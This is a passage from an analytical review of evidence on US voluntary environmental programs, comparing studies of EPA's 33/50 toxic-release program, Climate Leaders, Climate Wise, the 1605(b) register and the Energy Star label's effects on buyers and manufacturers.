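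Year effects cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Innes and Sam included them and still found a much larger benefit than Khanna and Damon had. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995, corrected for selection, and included a fixed term for each firm. They estimated that membership led to cuts equal to more than 45 percent of members' average releases in 1990. Between 70 and 85 percent of the reduction came in 1992, the first full year after most firms had joined, and Innes and Sam could not distinguish the additional effects of later years from zero.

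Innes and Sam's estimate of a 45 percent effect is hard to reconcile with the national totals. Members cut their releases by about 59 percent, so an effect that large implies they would have cut only about 14 percent without the program, far less than the 43 percent cut by non-members. The comparison is rough because Innes and Sam's sample and toxicity weights differ from those in the national figures.

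The selection correction has a positive coefficient, which means that hidden traits that made a firm more likely to join also went with higher releases. Correcting for those traits therefore makes the program's estimated effect larger, and much of the 45 percent depends on the correction being right.

Releases may have dropped sharply in the first year because companies acted quickly on their pledges, for example by replacing a solvent or repairing leaks. Firms may also have joined with projects already under way, which would have produced the same drop. Innes and Sam controlled for each firm's past enforcement record, research spending and size, but they had no data on what firms had planned before they joined.

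### Studies of plants

In Bi and Khanna's data, member firms owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants had made their own commitments. Counting every plant of a member firm as a participant therefore overstates the number of participants more than fivefold.

Bi and Khanna followed 12,463 plants in 48 states from 1988 to 1995, using a dynamic panel model. In their 2008 version, releases fell 35 percent faster each year at participating plants than at others. The plants that joined in 1991 accounted for this difference, while later joiners did not cut significantly more than plants that never joined. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), again found significantly faster cuts at participating plants, but a weaker effect when it used firm-level membership. Zhang and Khanna quote the published coefficients, which correspond to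 releases about 17 to 21 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

Vidovic and Khanna found no effect on toxic releases at the 2,034 plants they studied between 1991 and 1995. All of those plants belonged to member firms, so the comparison could miss cuts that parent firms made across all their plants.

There is some evidence that parent firms also cut releases at their non-participating plants. As a check on their main results, Zhang and Khanna looked at non-participating plants whose parent had a participating plant in the same industry. Compared with other non-members, releases fell almost as much at these sister plants (a coefficient of −0.32) as at participants (−0.35). If the program caused both declines, Vidovic and Khanna would have found little difference even though the program worked. But the parent firms may have been cleaning up all their plants for other reasons, in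 which case the program caused neither decline. Bi and Khanna also found a weaker effect when they counted sister plants as members, which should not have happened if those plants cut releases as much as participants did.

Vidovic and Khanna's estimates are also very imprecise. In one version of their model, reported in their supplement, participation cut releases by an estimated 10 percent or so, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a cut of about 63 percent to more than a doubling. Bi and Khanna's published estimate is well within that range. Such an imprecise result gives little reason to believe that the effect was zero.

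The same problem affects their attempt to reproduce Bi and Khanna's finding. They applied a similar method to their own data, including plants whose parents had never joined, and again found no significant effect. When they weighted releases by toxicity, the three estimates were all reductions, but the most precise had an interval from a cut of about 86 percent to a doubling. The method also assumes that chance events do not affect releases for several years, and two of the three models failed a standard test of that assumption. Their failure to reproduce the result shows that it is fragile, but not that the program did nothing.

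Bi and Khanna report that Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study of plants left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, compared releases before and after the program, and assumed that every plant of a member firm took part. She found significant reductions in some industries and in some types of release, such as releases to air, but not in others. Zhang and Khanna summarize the same study as finding no decline associated with participation. If effects differed this much between industries, a study of the chemical industry and a study of all manufacturing could reach different answers and both be right.

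Another reason for caution is that firms may have reduced their releases simply by recycling more, as Bi and Khanna point out, citing Gamper-Rabindran. Shipments to recyclers did not count toward the 33/50 totals, so a plant could make progress toward its goal without using less of a solvent. More recycling could still benefit the public, but it was not the pollution prevention that EPA wanted.

The two ozone-depleting chemicals made the program look more effective than it was. Their releases and transfers, about 14 percent of the program total in 1988, fell by 86 percent during the program, while those of the other 15 chemicals fell by 40 percent. The share of eligible plants that released either one dropped from 30 percent in 1988 to 7 percent in 1995, and among participating plants it dropped to 4 percent. The treaty phase-out would probably have produced these cuts anyway. But Bi and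 Khanna found that participation also reduced releases of the other 15 chemicals, so the phase-out does not explain their whole result.

Weighting chemicals by toxicity seems to matter less. Innes and Sam found similar effects with and without the weights, and Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect either way.

### Large and small polluters

Zhang and Khanna propose that the studies disagree because the program had opposite effects on different plants. In their theory, inspectors and the public scrutinize a firm less once it has promised to improve, which weakens its incentive to limit pollution. But joining also exposes the firm to accusations of greenwashing if it fails to deliver, and this risk grows quickly with the amount it releases. A heavy polluter therefore has a stronger reason to cut after it joins. A cleaner plant faces little of this risk, so it may free ride on the program's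 reputation and release more than it would have as a non-member.

They tested the theory on 8,670 plants in 11 industries from 1991 to 1996. They tried many levels of annual releases as the dividing line and chose the one that best explained which plants joined, about 81,000 pounds. They preferred a sample limited to plants that joined in 1991 and those that never joined, because the early joiners released far more and probably faced the most public pressure.

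| Estimated effect of joining on releases | Plants that joined in 1991 | All joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Plants above the dividing line | −55.3% | −61.6% |
| Plants below the dividing line | +113.4% | −16.7% |
| Average, without dividing the plants | −24.9% | −42.7% |

The increase among cleaner plants therefore appears in only one of the two samples. It would also affect total pollution less than the percentages suggest. A 113 percent increase at a plant that would have released 10,000 pounds adds about 11,000 pounds, while a 55 percent decrease at a plant that would have released 500,000 pounds removes about 277,000 pounds.

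*Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact*, Penn State's summary of the published paper, reports no big overall difference between members' and non-members' cuts in toxic releases. Only the major polluters among members cut more than non-members did.

Differences in how the studies measured releases could explain some of their disagreement. Innes and Sam used pounds, so a few very large polluters strongly influenced their estimate. Most of the plant studies used logarithms, which measure proportional changes and give a small plant's percentage cut as much weight as a large plant's. Zhang and Khanna note that their average coefficient, −0.29, resembles Innes and Sam's −0.35 for 1992, but the resemblance means little because the first is in logarithms and the second is in millions of toxicity-weighted pounds. Their theory is also hard to reconcile with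 Vidovic and Khanna's study, which found no effect even though the plants belonged to some of the largest polluters.

The percentages are hard to take literally. Zhang and Khanna's equation estimates how membership affects the change in releases from one year to the next. A plant that cut 55 percent more than it otherwise would have in each of five years would end up releasing less than 2 percent of what it would have released as a non-member. In the national totals, members' releases fell only about 29 percent relative to non-members' between 1990 and 1996.

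The method may also exaggerate the contrast between large and small polluters. If a plant that usually releases 75,000 pounds a year releases 100,000 in an unusually busy year, its releases will probably fall the next year whether or not it joins the program. Releases will probably rise after an unusually low year for the same reason. In the 2020 version, Zhang and Khanna divided members by the previous year's releases but did not divide non-members this way. Some of these ordinary changes could therefore appear in the results as effects of the program, with heavy polluters cutting releases and cleaner plants increasing them.

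They also did not measure public scrutiny directly. Large polluters might have cut more because they had cheaper reductions available, or because EPA followed up most persistently with the largest companies. The evidence that large polluters responded most is therefore stronger than the evidence that public scrutiny was the reason.

### Did inspectors go easier on members?

EPA had said that joining was "enforcement neutral," meaning that it would not go easier on members or give special scrutiny to companies that declined. Innes and Sam tested this against state and federal records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants.

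Regulators inspected 32.3 percent of members' plants in an average year in 1989–1991, before the program took effect, and 30.2 percent in 1992–1995. For non-members' plants, the figure rose from 25.4 to 28.2 percent. The annual rate of enforcement actions rose for both groups, but less for members (from 5.2 to 7.5 percent) than for non-members (from 6.1 to 10.6 percent).

Innes and Sam then controlled for each plant's earlier releases and compliance record, the size of its parent firm, and local conditions such as unemployment and air quality. They estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of an inspection by 26 percent and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. Their analysis of the number of inspections found a 37 percent reduction. In 1992, the first full year, membership had no clear effect on inspections, perhaps because EPA's technical help to new members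 brought some extra oversight.

Innes and Sam conclude that regulators implicitly rewarded firms for joining, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. The firms with the most inspections and enforcement actions were also the most likely to join, which fits that conclusion. But the estimate of this reward depends heavily on the statistical controls. The average number of inspections per plant rose by almost the same amount for members and non-members. Innes and Sam attribute this to regulators' growing attention to large firms, which would have raised members' inspections more if they had not joined.

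The records also combine state and federal regulators, so they do not show whether EPA broke its word. State inspectors could have treated membership as a sign of good behavior without instruction from EPA. Either way, companies would have had fewer inspections and legal disputes in return for an unenforceable promise. That benefit is more tangible than EPA's certificates and helps explain why heavily regulated firms joined. Because members were under lighter supervision, any cuts they made in their releases did not result from closer inspection.

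### How plants cut releases, and what lasted

EPA preferred that companies prevent waste by changing their materials or processes. It ranked recycling second, burning waste to recover energy third and treating it last. But it counted reductions equally toward the 33/50 goals, whichever method a firm used.

Some members did what EPA preferred. Eaton Corporation, a manufacturer, decided to replace a chlorinated solvent it used to clean metal parts. Eastman Kodak could not find a substitute for dichloromethane, so it set out to change its equipment and processes. Both examples come from *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017), which also uses data on about 12,000 plants to estimate how much a parent firm's membership changed the probability that a plant would use each method for the 17 chemicals. The table shows these estimates in percentage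 points.

| Method | 1991–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing waste at the source | +9 | −5 | No clear effect |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Energy recovery | +10 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

Membership had its largest effect on treatment, the method EPA liked least. Source reduction increased during the program, but only temporarily. This suggests that a target for total releases encourages firms to cut them in the easiest way, although treating a toxic chemical is still better than releasing it.

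EPA did not publish figures on these methods for the years before the program, so members may already have been using treatment more often. To separate the program's effect from selection, McGuire and colleagues used as an instrument whether the parent firm was among the first 600 companies EPA invited. This instrument is imperfect because those companies were the largest polluters. Controlling for the parent's 1990 releases, as they did, reduces the problem but may not remove it. They also recorded only whether a plant used each method, not how many pounds of releases it prevented.

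Changes in management may also have contributed. Sam, Innes and Khanna, in *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work*, studied how joining was related to firms' adoption of formal environmental management systems. According to Bi and Khanna, later results from this research showed that members were more likely to adopt such systems, which reduced their releases further. Membership still had a separate effect after the analysis accounted for the systems.

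Evidence on releases after 1995 is mixed. McGuire and colleagues report that Bi and Khanna found no effect in the two years after the program ended. But Hoang and colleagues, who also wrote the 2017 study, followed about 20,000 plants, weighted releases by toxicity, and found that the cuts continued. They estimate that membership reduced releases of the 17 chemicals by as much as 66 percent during the program and by a further 20 to 30 percent between 1996 and 2013.

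Hoang and colleagues also found reductions in chemicals that the program did not target. These reached 27 percent during the program and as much as 60 percent afterward. They interpret this as a lasting effect of the program, with firms using the skills they had learned from controlling some chemicals to control others. That could well have happened, since a new treatment system may remove several chemicals at once. But an effect on untargeted chemicals that grows for nearly two decades after a program ends might also reflect other differences between members and non-members. Members were mostly large companies, which may have closed old plants, moved production or faced more public pressure than others did. The long-term estimates are therefore weaker evidence of the program's effect than those from 1991 to 1995.

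It is also unclear whether members became more innovative. In 2016, Hoang and colleagues found that members adopted more source reduction measures during the program and after it, though the effect faded over time. In the 2017 version, the effect disappeared as soon as the program ended. The team also cites Carrion-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013), who found that members filed fewer patents after 1995 than they would have otherwise.

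### How large was the effect?

| Study | Comparison | Years | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Firms in the chemical industry | 1989–1993 | Cut of less than 19% |
| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | Plants, without the two ozone-depleting chemicals | Before and after the program | Cuts in some industries only |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Firms in 19 industry groups | 1991–1995 | None |
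| Innes and Sam (2008) | 319 manufacturing firms | 1989–1995 | Cut of over 45% of 1990 releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2011) | 2,034 plants of 197 member firms | 1991–1995 | None detected, but imprecise |
| Bi and Khanna (2012) | Plants; 12,463 in the 2008 version | 1988–1995 | Cut of about 17–21% |
| Hoang and colleagues (2016) | About 20,000 plants | Through 2013 | Cut of up to 66%, with more after 1995 |
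| Zhang and Khanna (2020) | 8,670 plants | 1991–1996 | Large cuts at heavy polluters; small cuts or increases elsewhere |

The program probably led some members to cut their releases, most likely the heavy polluters that joined in 1991. Bi and Khanna found an effect only among firms that joined in the first year, Innes and Sam found that most of the reduction came almost immediately, and Zhang and Khanna found the largest cuts at the most polluting plants. But these studies use much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments would be.

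A reduction of around 20 percent is more believable than one of 45 percent or more. It is close to the estimates in Khanna and Damon and in Bi and Khanna, and it does not imply that members would have cut releases far less than non-members without the program. If the program led every member to cut its releases by 20 percent, it would account for about 6 percentage points of the 52 percent national decline between 1990 and 1996.

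Zhang and Khanna's estimate of the average cut for all joiners ranges from about 11 percent to about 49 percent, depending on which variables they use to predict who joined. Because firms were not randomly assigned to the program, the true effect could still be zero. The total effect could also be larger than estimated if the program persuaded non-members to cut their releases too.

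## Did Climate Leaders members cut greenhouse gases more than other firms?

Nobody knows, because no published study appears to have compared the emissions of Climate Leaders members with those of similar companies that did not join, mainly for lack of data. Researchers could study 33/50 because the law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases. Most companies did not have to report greenhouse gases until EPA's first mandatory reporting rule took effect in January 2010, according to FMLink's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs*, and EPA closed Climate Leaders the following year. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, wanted to control for each company's emissions but found figures for only a small sample and a few years.

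Electricity was an exception, because EPA had a database of carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. GAO used it to calculate that ten members produced nearly 18 percent of the emissions from US electricity generation in 2000. A researcher could have compared these ten with other power companies, but such a small group would have given an imprecise answer, and American Electric Power alone produced almost half of the group's emissions.

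For a master's project, *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program*, Futran (2011) evaluated the program by interviewing nine representatives of member companies and four EPA employees. Futran did not compare emissions and acknowledges that the companies most likely to benefit were also more likely to join.

### EPA's own figures

By the time of EPA's *ENERGY STAR and Other Climate Protection Partnerships 2009 Annual Report*, published in December 2010, 29 members had met their goals and 19 of those were pursuing new ones. At least 55 percent of members had announced a goal. EPA recognized a success only after approving the company's base-year inventory, according to its *Achieving a Climate Leaders GHG Reduction Goal*.

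A company that met its goal might have cut its emissions just as much without the program. EPA tried to address this by requiring each goal to beat the agency's projection for the company's sector and to start from a recent base year, so that companies could not count cuts they had made before joining.

The sector projection was a rough estimate of what members would have emitted without the program, but such forecasts can quickly go out of date. In 2002 the government's energy statisticians expected US emissions per dollar of economic output to fall 14 percent by 2012. By 2006 they expected 17 percent, largely because energy prices had risen. A company whose goal was based on an older forecast could beat it just by responding to prices as other companies did. The recession of 2008–2009 then cut production, which made goals for total emissions easier to meet, although EPA checked that companies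 were not meeting their goals simply by shrinking or outsourcing.

EPA also published estimates of the members' combined cuts. They appear in GAO's review, EPA's *Benefits of Partnership*, EPA head Lisa Jackson's *Remarks at the EPA Climate Leaders Meeting* (2009), a report in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, and the 2009 annual report. Some are in tons of carbon, each equal to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide. The table converts them all to carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts each gas by its warming effect.

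| Source of the figure | Million metric tons a year | What EPA was estimating |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, for 2005 | 29 | Cuts expected from the first 35 members with goals |
| EPA, 2008 | More than 40 | Cuts if members met their goals |
| Jackson, December 2009 | 18 | Cuts members had made |
| Automotive Fleet, December 2009 | About 50 | Cuts members were making |
| EPA, December 2010 | About 22 on average | Cuts expected from goals, 2005–2012 |

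The larger of the two figures from December 2009 is almost three times the smaller, and it is probably a projection. When the program had 284 members, EPA wrote in a news release that their reductions "will prevent" more than 50 million tons a year.

None of these figures measures the effect of the program. EPA calculated the 2005 estimate by adding up the annual reductions it expected from members' goals, so the estimate includes cuts they would have made anyway. EPA officials told GAO that it was not an official estimate of the program's effect, because members might count the same cuts under other programs. Of the 74 members in November 2005, 60 belonged to at least one other voluntary EPA program, and IBM belonged to 11. The 2009 annual report's table of emissions avoided through EPA's climate partnerships does not list Climate Leaders.

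### What the auditors found

Of the 38 companies whose goals GAO reviewed, 19 promised to cut total emissions, 18 promised to cut emissions intensity and one promised both. Nine goals covered operations worldwide, while the others covered only the United States or North America. General Electric promised to cut its total emissions by 1 percent between 2004 and 2012. The chip maker Advanced Micro Devices promised to cut its emissions relative to production by 40 percent between 2002 and 2007, so its total emissions could still rise if production grew by more than two thirds.

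Members that were slow to set goals sometimes had good reasons. EPA did not finish its reporting guidelines until April 2004, two years after the program opened, and companies took two years on average to complete their first inventory. One member was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit that would affect its emissions. EPA officials thought that only two of the 74 members were failing to work promptly toward their reporting duties. Because of the delays, only ten companies had both a final inventory and annual data through 2004 by late 2005, so there were few results to evaluate.

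The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) examined 11 of EPA's voluntary climate programs, most of them for a single industry, such as aluminum or landfills. Climate Leaders was not among them, but the audit's main argument applies to it too. Companies are reluctant to spend money on something optional, so voluntary programs are likely to achieve mostly cuts that pay for themselves. According to EPA's estimates for each industry, the industries could avoid 19 percent of the emissions projected for 2010 at no net cost, and 43 percent at $15 a ton.

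The auditors treated the 19 percent as a ceiling. It is based on the assumptions that companies make every cut that pays for itself, but never pay for cuts to improve their reputation. It is not an estimate of the programs' effect, because companies have a reason to make profitable cuts without any program.

Eight of the 11 programs had weak data. For example, only 12 percent of the members of WasteWise, a waste reduction program, reported annual results. Program managers told the auditors that stricter requirements would drive members away. Climate Leaders demanded more of its members than these programs did and had far fewer members than WasteWise, which had 1,900.

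### What happened to members' share prices

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn asked whether investors thought joining Climate Leaders would cost a company money. They began with the 181 companies that joined between 2002 and 2008. They dropped private and foreign companies, as well as announcements that they could not date or that coincided with other major company news. This left 74 announcements of joining and 23 of a reduction goal.

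For each company, they estimated how its shares usually moved with the stock market over the previous 250 or so trading days. They then calculated how far the shares departed from that pattern around the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share's return responds to the market's. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1 falls 0.5 percent on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent, its abnormal return is −1 percent. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn added up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

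Shares fell by an average of 1.0 percent when companies joined, with negative returns for 39 of 58 companies, and by 1.1 percent when they announced a goal, with negative returns for 12 of 16. These figures exclude the autumn of 2008, when the financial crisis made share prices extremely volatile. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also studied companies that endorsed the principles of Ceres, a private environmental network. When they pooled all the announcements and included that autumn, the average fall was only 0.2 percent, which could easily be chance.

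Keele and DeHart (2011), in *Partners of USEPA Climate Leaders*, also found significant falls in two of the three periods they tested, but no significant change on the day of the announcement. Both studies cover the same program, so they probably share many companies and are not independent evidence.

The simplest explanation is that investors expected members to spend more on cutting emissions than they would get back. If so, members were promising more than they would have done anyway. But investors may have just learned about projects a company had already planned. In that case, its shares would fall even if the program had no effect on its emissions. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn also concede that joining might reveal something else about a company, such as a shortage of profitable investments.

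The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. The 58 companies lost an average of $3 billion each in market value. If these companies alone made all of the 50 million tons of annual cuts in EPA's highest estimate, at $100 a ton, each would pay about $86 million a year. That cost, continued forever and discounted at 5 percent a year, is worth about $1.7 billion today. Even under these generous assumptions, the cuts would explain little more than half of the loss. Investors may have overestimated the costs, or much of the fall may have had other causes.

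The study also compares members with 1,237 of their industry rivals, which gives some evidence about who joined. Companies with good environmental records were more likely to join, as were those whose shareholders had filed proposals about climate change, although only ten companies in the sample had received such a proposal. Kolwey and Shepard interviewed nine large industrial members early in the program for *Voluntary GHG Reductions* and found that most already had a strong environmental policy. Members might therefore have cut emissions more than other companies even without the program.

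### Evidence from Climate Wise and 1605(b)

The closest rigorous evidence comes from two programs of the 1990s, EPA's Climate Wise program for manufacturers and the Department of Energy's Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program. The second, usually called 1605(b) after the section of the 1992 Energy Policy Act that created it, was only a register where companies could report their emissions and any reductions.

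*Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the United States* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2010) uses plants' spending on fuel and electricity in place of the missing emissions data. The spending figures come from confidential Census Bureau records on manufacturing plants, which cover both plants that joined a program and plants that did not. The study matches participating plants with similar nonparticipants and compares how their spending changed, using data through 2001.

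| Effect of participating on | Climate Wise | 1605(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel spending | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Electricity spending | Rise of 3–5%, gone after two years | Fall of 4–8%, lasting at least three years |

Pizer and colleagues conclude that neither Climate Wise nor 1605(b) reduced energy spending by more than 10 percent, and that the reductions were probably less than 5 percent. *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, the final report to EPA by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, discounts the rise in electricity spending under Climate Wise and judges that the program's effect on emissions was at most negligible. The evidence for 1605(b) is stronger, but most organizations that reported to it also belonged to other government programs, which may account for part of the fall in their electricity spending. The reporting form did not record which other programs they belonged to.

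Spending is an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that negotiates a cheaper electricity contract spends less without using less power, and one that switches from coal to natural gas may spend more while emitting less. The records also exclude gases that do not come from burning fuel, such as the perfluorocarbons that escape from aluminum smelters. Matching also could not account for whether a plant's managers had already decided to save energy.

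Morgenstern and colleagues did not find the small effects surprising. Companies pay for energy, so they had long been looking for ways to use less of it. By contrast, many had paid little attention to their toxic releases until the late 1980s. Plants could also treat toxic waste before releasing it, as many 33/50 members did, but they had no practical way to remove carbon dioxide from their exhaust, so most had to use less energy to cut emissions.

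### Selective reporting

The 1605(b) register also shows why companies' own reports are a poor guide to their total emissions. A company could report a single project and leave out the rest of its operations, so one that cut emissions by 100,000 tons at one power plant and raised them by 300,000 tons at another could report a reduction of 100,000 tons. Companies certified their own figures, and the program did not require supporting documents or an outside check. EPA agreed with the Inspector General's auditors that these rules were not rigorous enough.

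*Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared electric utilities' 1605(b) reports with their actual emissions. As a group, utilities that reported claimed reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions from utilities that did not report fell. Participation had no significant effect on changes in a utility's emissions per unit of electricity. These results do not contradict the fall in electricity spending that Pizer and colleagues found, because that study covered manufacturing plants.

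Climate Leaders made this kind of selection harder by requiring a company-wide inventory, but companies could still propose whichever type of goal suited them better.

### How far do these results apply to Climate Leaders?

Climate Leaders might have achieved more than the earlier programs. Unlike 1605(b), it required members to agree on a goal with EPA. It also covered some gases that companies could cut without using less energy. Energy prices rose during the 2000s, which made saving energy more profitable, although this applied to non-members too.

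Climate Leaders was otherwise similar to Climate Wise. Both programs gave members publicity and technical help, and neither imposed a serious penalty for failing. Firms also had the same financial reason to save energy whether or not they joined. An effect of a few percent is therefore a reasonable guess, but the effect could also be zero.

Members produced a little more than 8 percent of US emissions, or about 580 million tons a year based on the 2005 national total. If the program cut members' emissions by 5 percent, it prevented about 29 million tons a year, or 0.4 percent of national emissions. That is within the range of EPA's estimates, so EPA's estimates are not implausibly large. But 5 percent is the most that Pizer and colleagues thought likely for the earlier programs, and EPA never estimated how much of the reduction would have happened without Climate Leaders.

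## Did the Energy Star label save energy that would otherwise have been used?

Members of 33/50 cut pollution at their own plants, but any savings from Energy Star products occur in the homes and offices of the people who buy them. Comparing member firms with non-members therefore reveals little about Energy Star's effect, which depends on what people would have bought and what manufacturers would have built without the label.

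### How a label can save energy

EPA sets an efficiency threshold for each type of product, typically at a level that about a quarter of models meet. Manufacturers put the label on those models, and some buyers choose them over less efficient ones because of it. This gives manufacturers a reason to redesign other models to reach the threshold. EPA tightens the threshold from time to time, usually with a year's notice, and models that fall short lose the label.

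The label saves energy only if it changes what someone buys or what a manufacturer builds. Suppose people buy 500,000 labeled refrigerators in a year, and each uses 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year less than an unlabeled model. Counting every labeled sale gives a saving of 50 million kWh a year. But if 400,000 of those buyers would have chosen the same refrigerator anyway, the label changed only 100,000 purchases and saved 10 million kWh a year.

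The saving shrinks further if the label discourages manufacturers from doing better than the threshold. Suppose that without the label, they would also have sold a 400 kWh model, and 20,000 people would have bought it instead of a 500 kWh model.

| Annual use per refrigerator | Sales with the label | Sales without it | Sales without it, if a better model existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kWh | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
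| 500 kWh | 500,000 | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| 600 kWh | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Total use (million kWh) | 550 | 560 | 558 |
| Saving due to the label (million kWh) | | 10 | 8 |

If 100,000 people would have bought the better model without the label, the label would have saved no energy through their purchases. It may still save energy if manufacturers also use the parts they develop for labeled models in unlabeled ones.

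### How EPA calculated its savings

For 2006, EPA credited Energy Star with preventing about 138 million metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions and saving Americans $14 billion on their energy bills. Products accounted for 57 million tons, commercial buildings for 56 million, industry for 24 million and homes for about 1.5 million. These figures come from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Validate Reported ENERGY STAR Benefits* (2008), which gives the emissions in tons of carbon rather than carbon dioxide.

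EPA estimated the savings from products by multiplying the number of labeled units shipped by the energy it assumed each one saved compared with an ordinary product. It then added the savings from units sold in earlier years that were probably still in use. A flow chart of the method refers to shipments "due to program," so EPA may have excluded some sales that would have happened anyway.

The auditors could not match EPA's shipment totals to manufacturers' reports in 18 of the 29 product categories they checked. EPA had counted 13.9 million computer monitors, while manufacturers and their associations had reported 34.6 million. EPA's total was too low in 13 of the 18 categories, so the errors make its savings estimate unreliable but don't show that it was too high.

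Another problem was that EPA credited Energy Star with savings from products that lost the label when it tightened a threshold. EPA reasoned that manufacturers would keep making these products as efficiently as before, which is plausible, but it had no sales figures for them. For example, a stricter threshold for DVD players took effect in 2003, and when sales of labeled players later fell, EPA's model added enough assumed sales of unlabeled players to keep the total at its 2003 level. Removing such assumed sales reduced the 2006 savings from the products EPA managed by only about 6 percent, from 70.5 to 66.3 billion kWh.

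A larger uncertainty is how much energy people would have used without the label. For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), auditors bought two units each of selected models of audio equipment (which EPA classed as DVD products), computer monitors and printers, and had a government laboratory test them.

| | Labeled units that met the threshold | Unlabeled units that met it |
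|---|---|---|
| DVD products | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Computer monitors | 40 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Printers | 38 of 40 | 4 of 10 |

Most of the unlabeled units would therefore have qualified for the label. Someone who bought a labeled monitor instead of an unlabeled one might have saved little or no energy. But the auditors tested only five unlabeled models of each type, and some of these may have been efficient because of Energy Star. The same difficulty arises when a voluntary program changes non-members.

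EPA's method also had an error that understated savings. According to the auditors, it assumed that labeled products only just met the threshold, but most did better. The labeled DVD products used an average of 0.56 watts on standby, when the limit was 1 watt. The tests therefore gave reason to doubt EPA's estimate but didn't provide a better one. In *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation* (2010), the Inspector General recommended that EPA develop valid and reliable measures of the program's benefits, and EPA agreed.

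### How buyers respond

Houde (2018) studied about 137,000 refrigerator purchases at a large US retailer between 2008 and 2011 in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*. Refrigerators suit this kind of study because their energy use depends little on how people use them. Hundreds of models also lost the label in April 2008, when EPA tightened the threshold, so Houde could observe sales of the same refrigerator with and without the label.

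American refrigerators also carry a mandatory yellow label, EnergyGuide, which gives their electricity use and estimated running cost. Houde fitted a model in which some buyers work out the running cost, others rely on Energy Star, and the rest ignore energy altogether. Houde did not observe which group each buyer belonged to, so the size of each group was inferred from how sales varied with prices, local electricity costs and the presence of the Energy Star label.

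| Household income | Consider running costs | Rely on Energy Star | Ignore energy | Extra that Energy Star buyers would pay for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| Over $100,000 | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are on top of the value of the energy saved. Buyers may enjoy doing something for the environment, or they may wrongly take the label as a sign of better overall quality.

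On average, about 16 percent of buyers relied on the label, which would be 160,000 people in the invented market. Even if all of them would otherwise have bought a 600 kWh refrigerator, they would save only 16 million kWh, about a third of the 50 million from the simple calculation.

The label may even lead some buyers to use more energy. It doesn't distinguish between a refrigerator that barely qualifies and one that is much more efficient, so a buyer who would otherwise have compared running costs may choose the less efficient one. Houde therefore calls the label's effect on total energy use ambiguous. This problem may be smaller for products without a mandatory energy label, because their buyers have less information about energy use to overlook.

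Energy Star can also influence purchases through other policies. Utilities and states offer rebates on labeled appliances. Houde counted 133 utility rebate programs for labeled refrigerators in 2010. Federal agencies generally have to buy labeled products or others the government has designated as efficient. Any energy saved this way is partly due to the rebate or purchasing rule, which could have used another efficiency standard if Energy Star had not existed.

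### How manufacturers respond

The clearest evidence that the label affects manufacturers comes from the refrigerators they chose to build. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2022) compared the energy use of refrigerator models on the US market from 2003 to 2011 with the federal limit. Most models fell into two clusters, one just meeting the federal limit and the other just meeting the Energy Star threshold. The second cluster moved each time EPA tightened the threshold, from 10 to 15 percent below the federal limit in January 2004 and to 20 percent below in April 2008.

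Manufacturers began offering models that met a new threshold the same year EPA announced it. This pattern could not have arisen by chance, and technical progress alone would not make models stop improving exactly where they earn a label. Rebates tied to the label may have strengthened the response, but they depended on the same threshold.

Clustering at the threshold does not show how much energy the label saved. Manufacturers may have improved less efficient designs to earn the label, or abandoned more efficient ones because they would earn no further recognition. Few refrigerators did much better than the threshold, except when EPA had announced a stricter one. The share of models that only just met the federal minimum fell between revisions, which suggests that manufacturers improved at least some less efficient designs to earn the label, though better technology could also have contributed.

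The Energy Star threshold also allows more electricity for larger refrigerators and for features such as ice makers. Models that met the 2008 threshold averaged 27.6 cubic feet, and 71 percent had an ice maker. Models that never qualified averaged 26.2 cubic feet, and 40 percent had one. The qualifying models still used about 18 percent less electricity on average, 504 kWh a year instead of 615. But a buyer who chose a large labeled refrigerator over a small unlabeled one might not have saved any electricity.

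Manufacturers and retailers charge more for refrigerators with the label. Houde estimated this premium by comparing price changes for refrigerators that lost the label in 2008 with those for refrigerators that kept it or never had it. He also made two other comparisons, one using models that lost the label in 2010 because of a faulty test procedure and one using nearly identical models that differed only in energy use. Across the three comparisons, the premium was 1 to 6 percent. In 2008 the price difference arose mostly because other refrigerators became more expensive, not because those that lost the label became cheaper. The premium is further evidence that buyers value the label, but it also discourages some people from buying efficient models.

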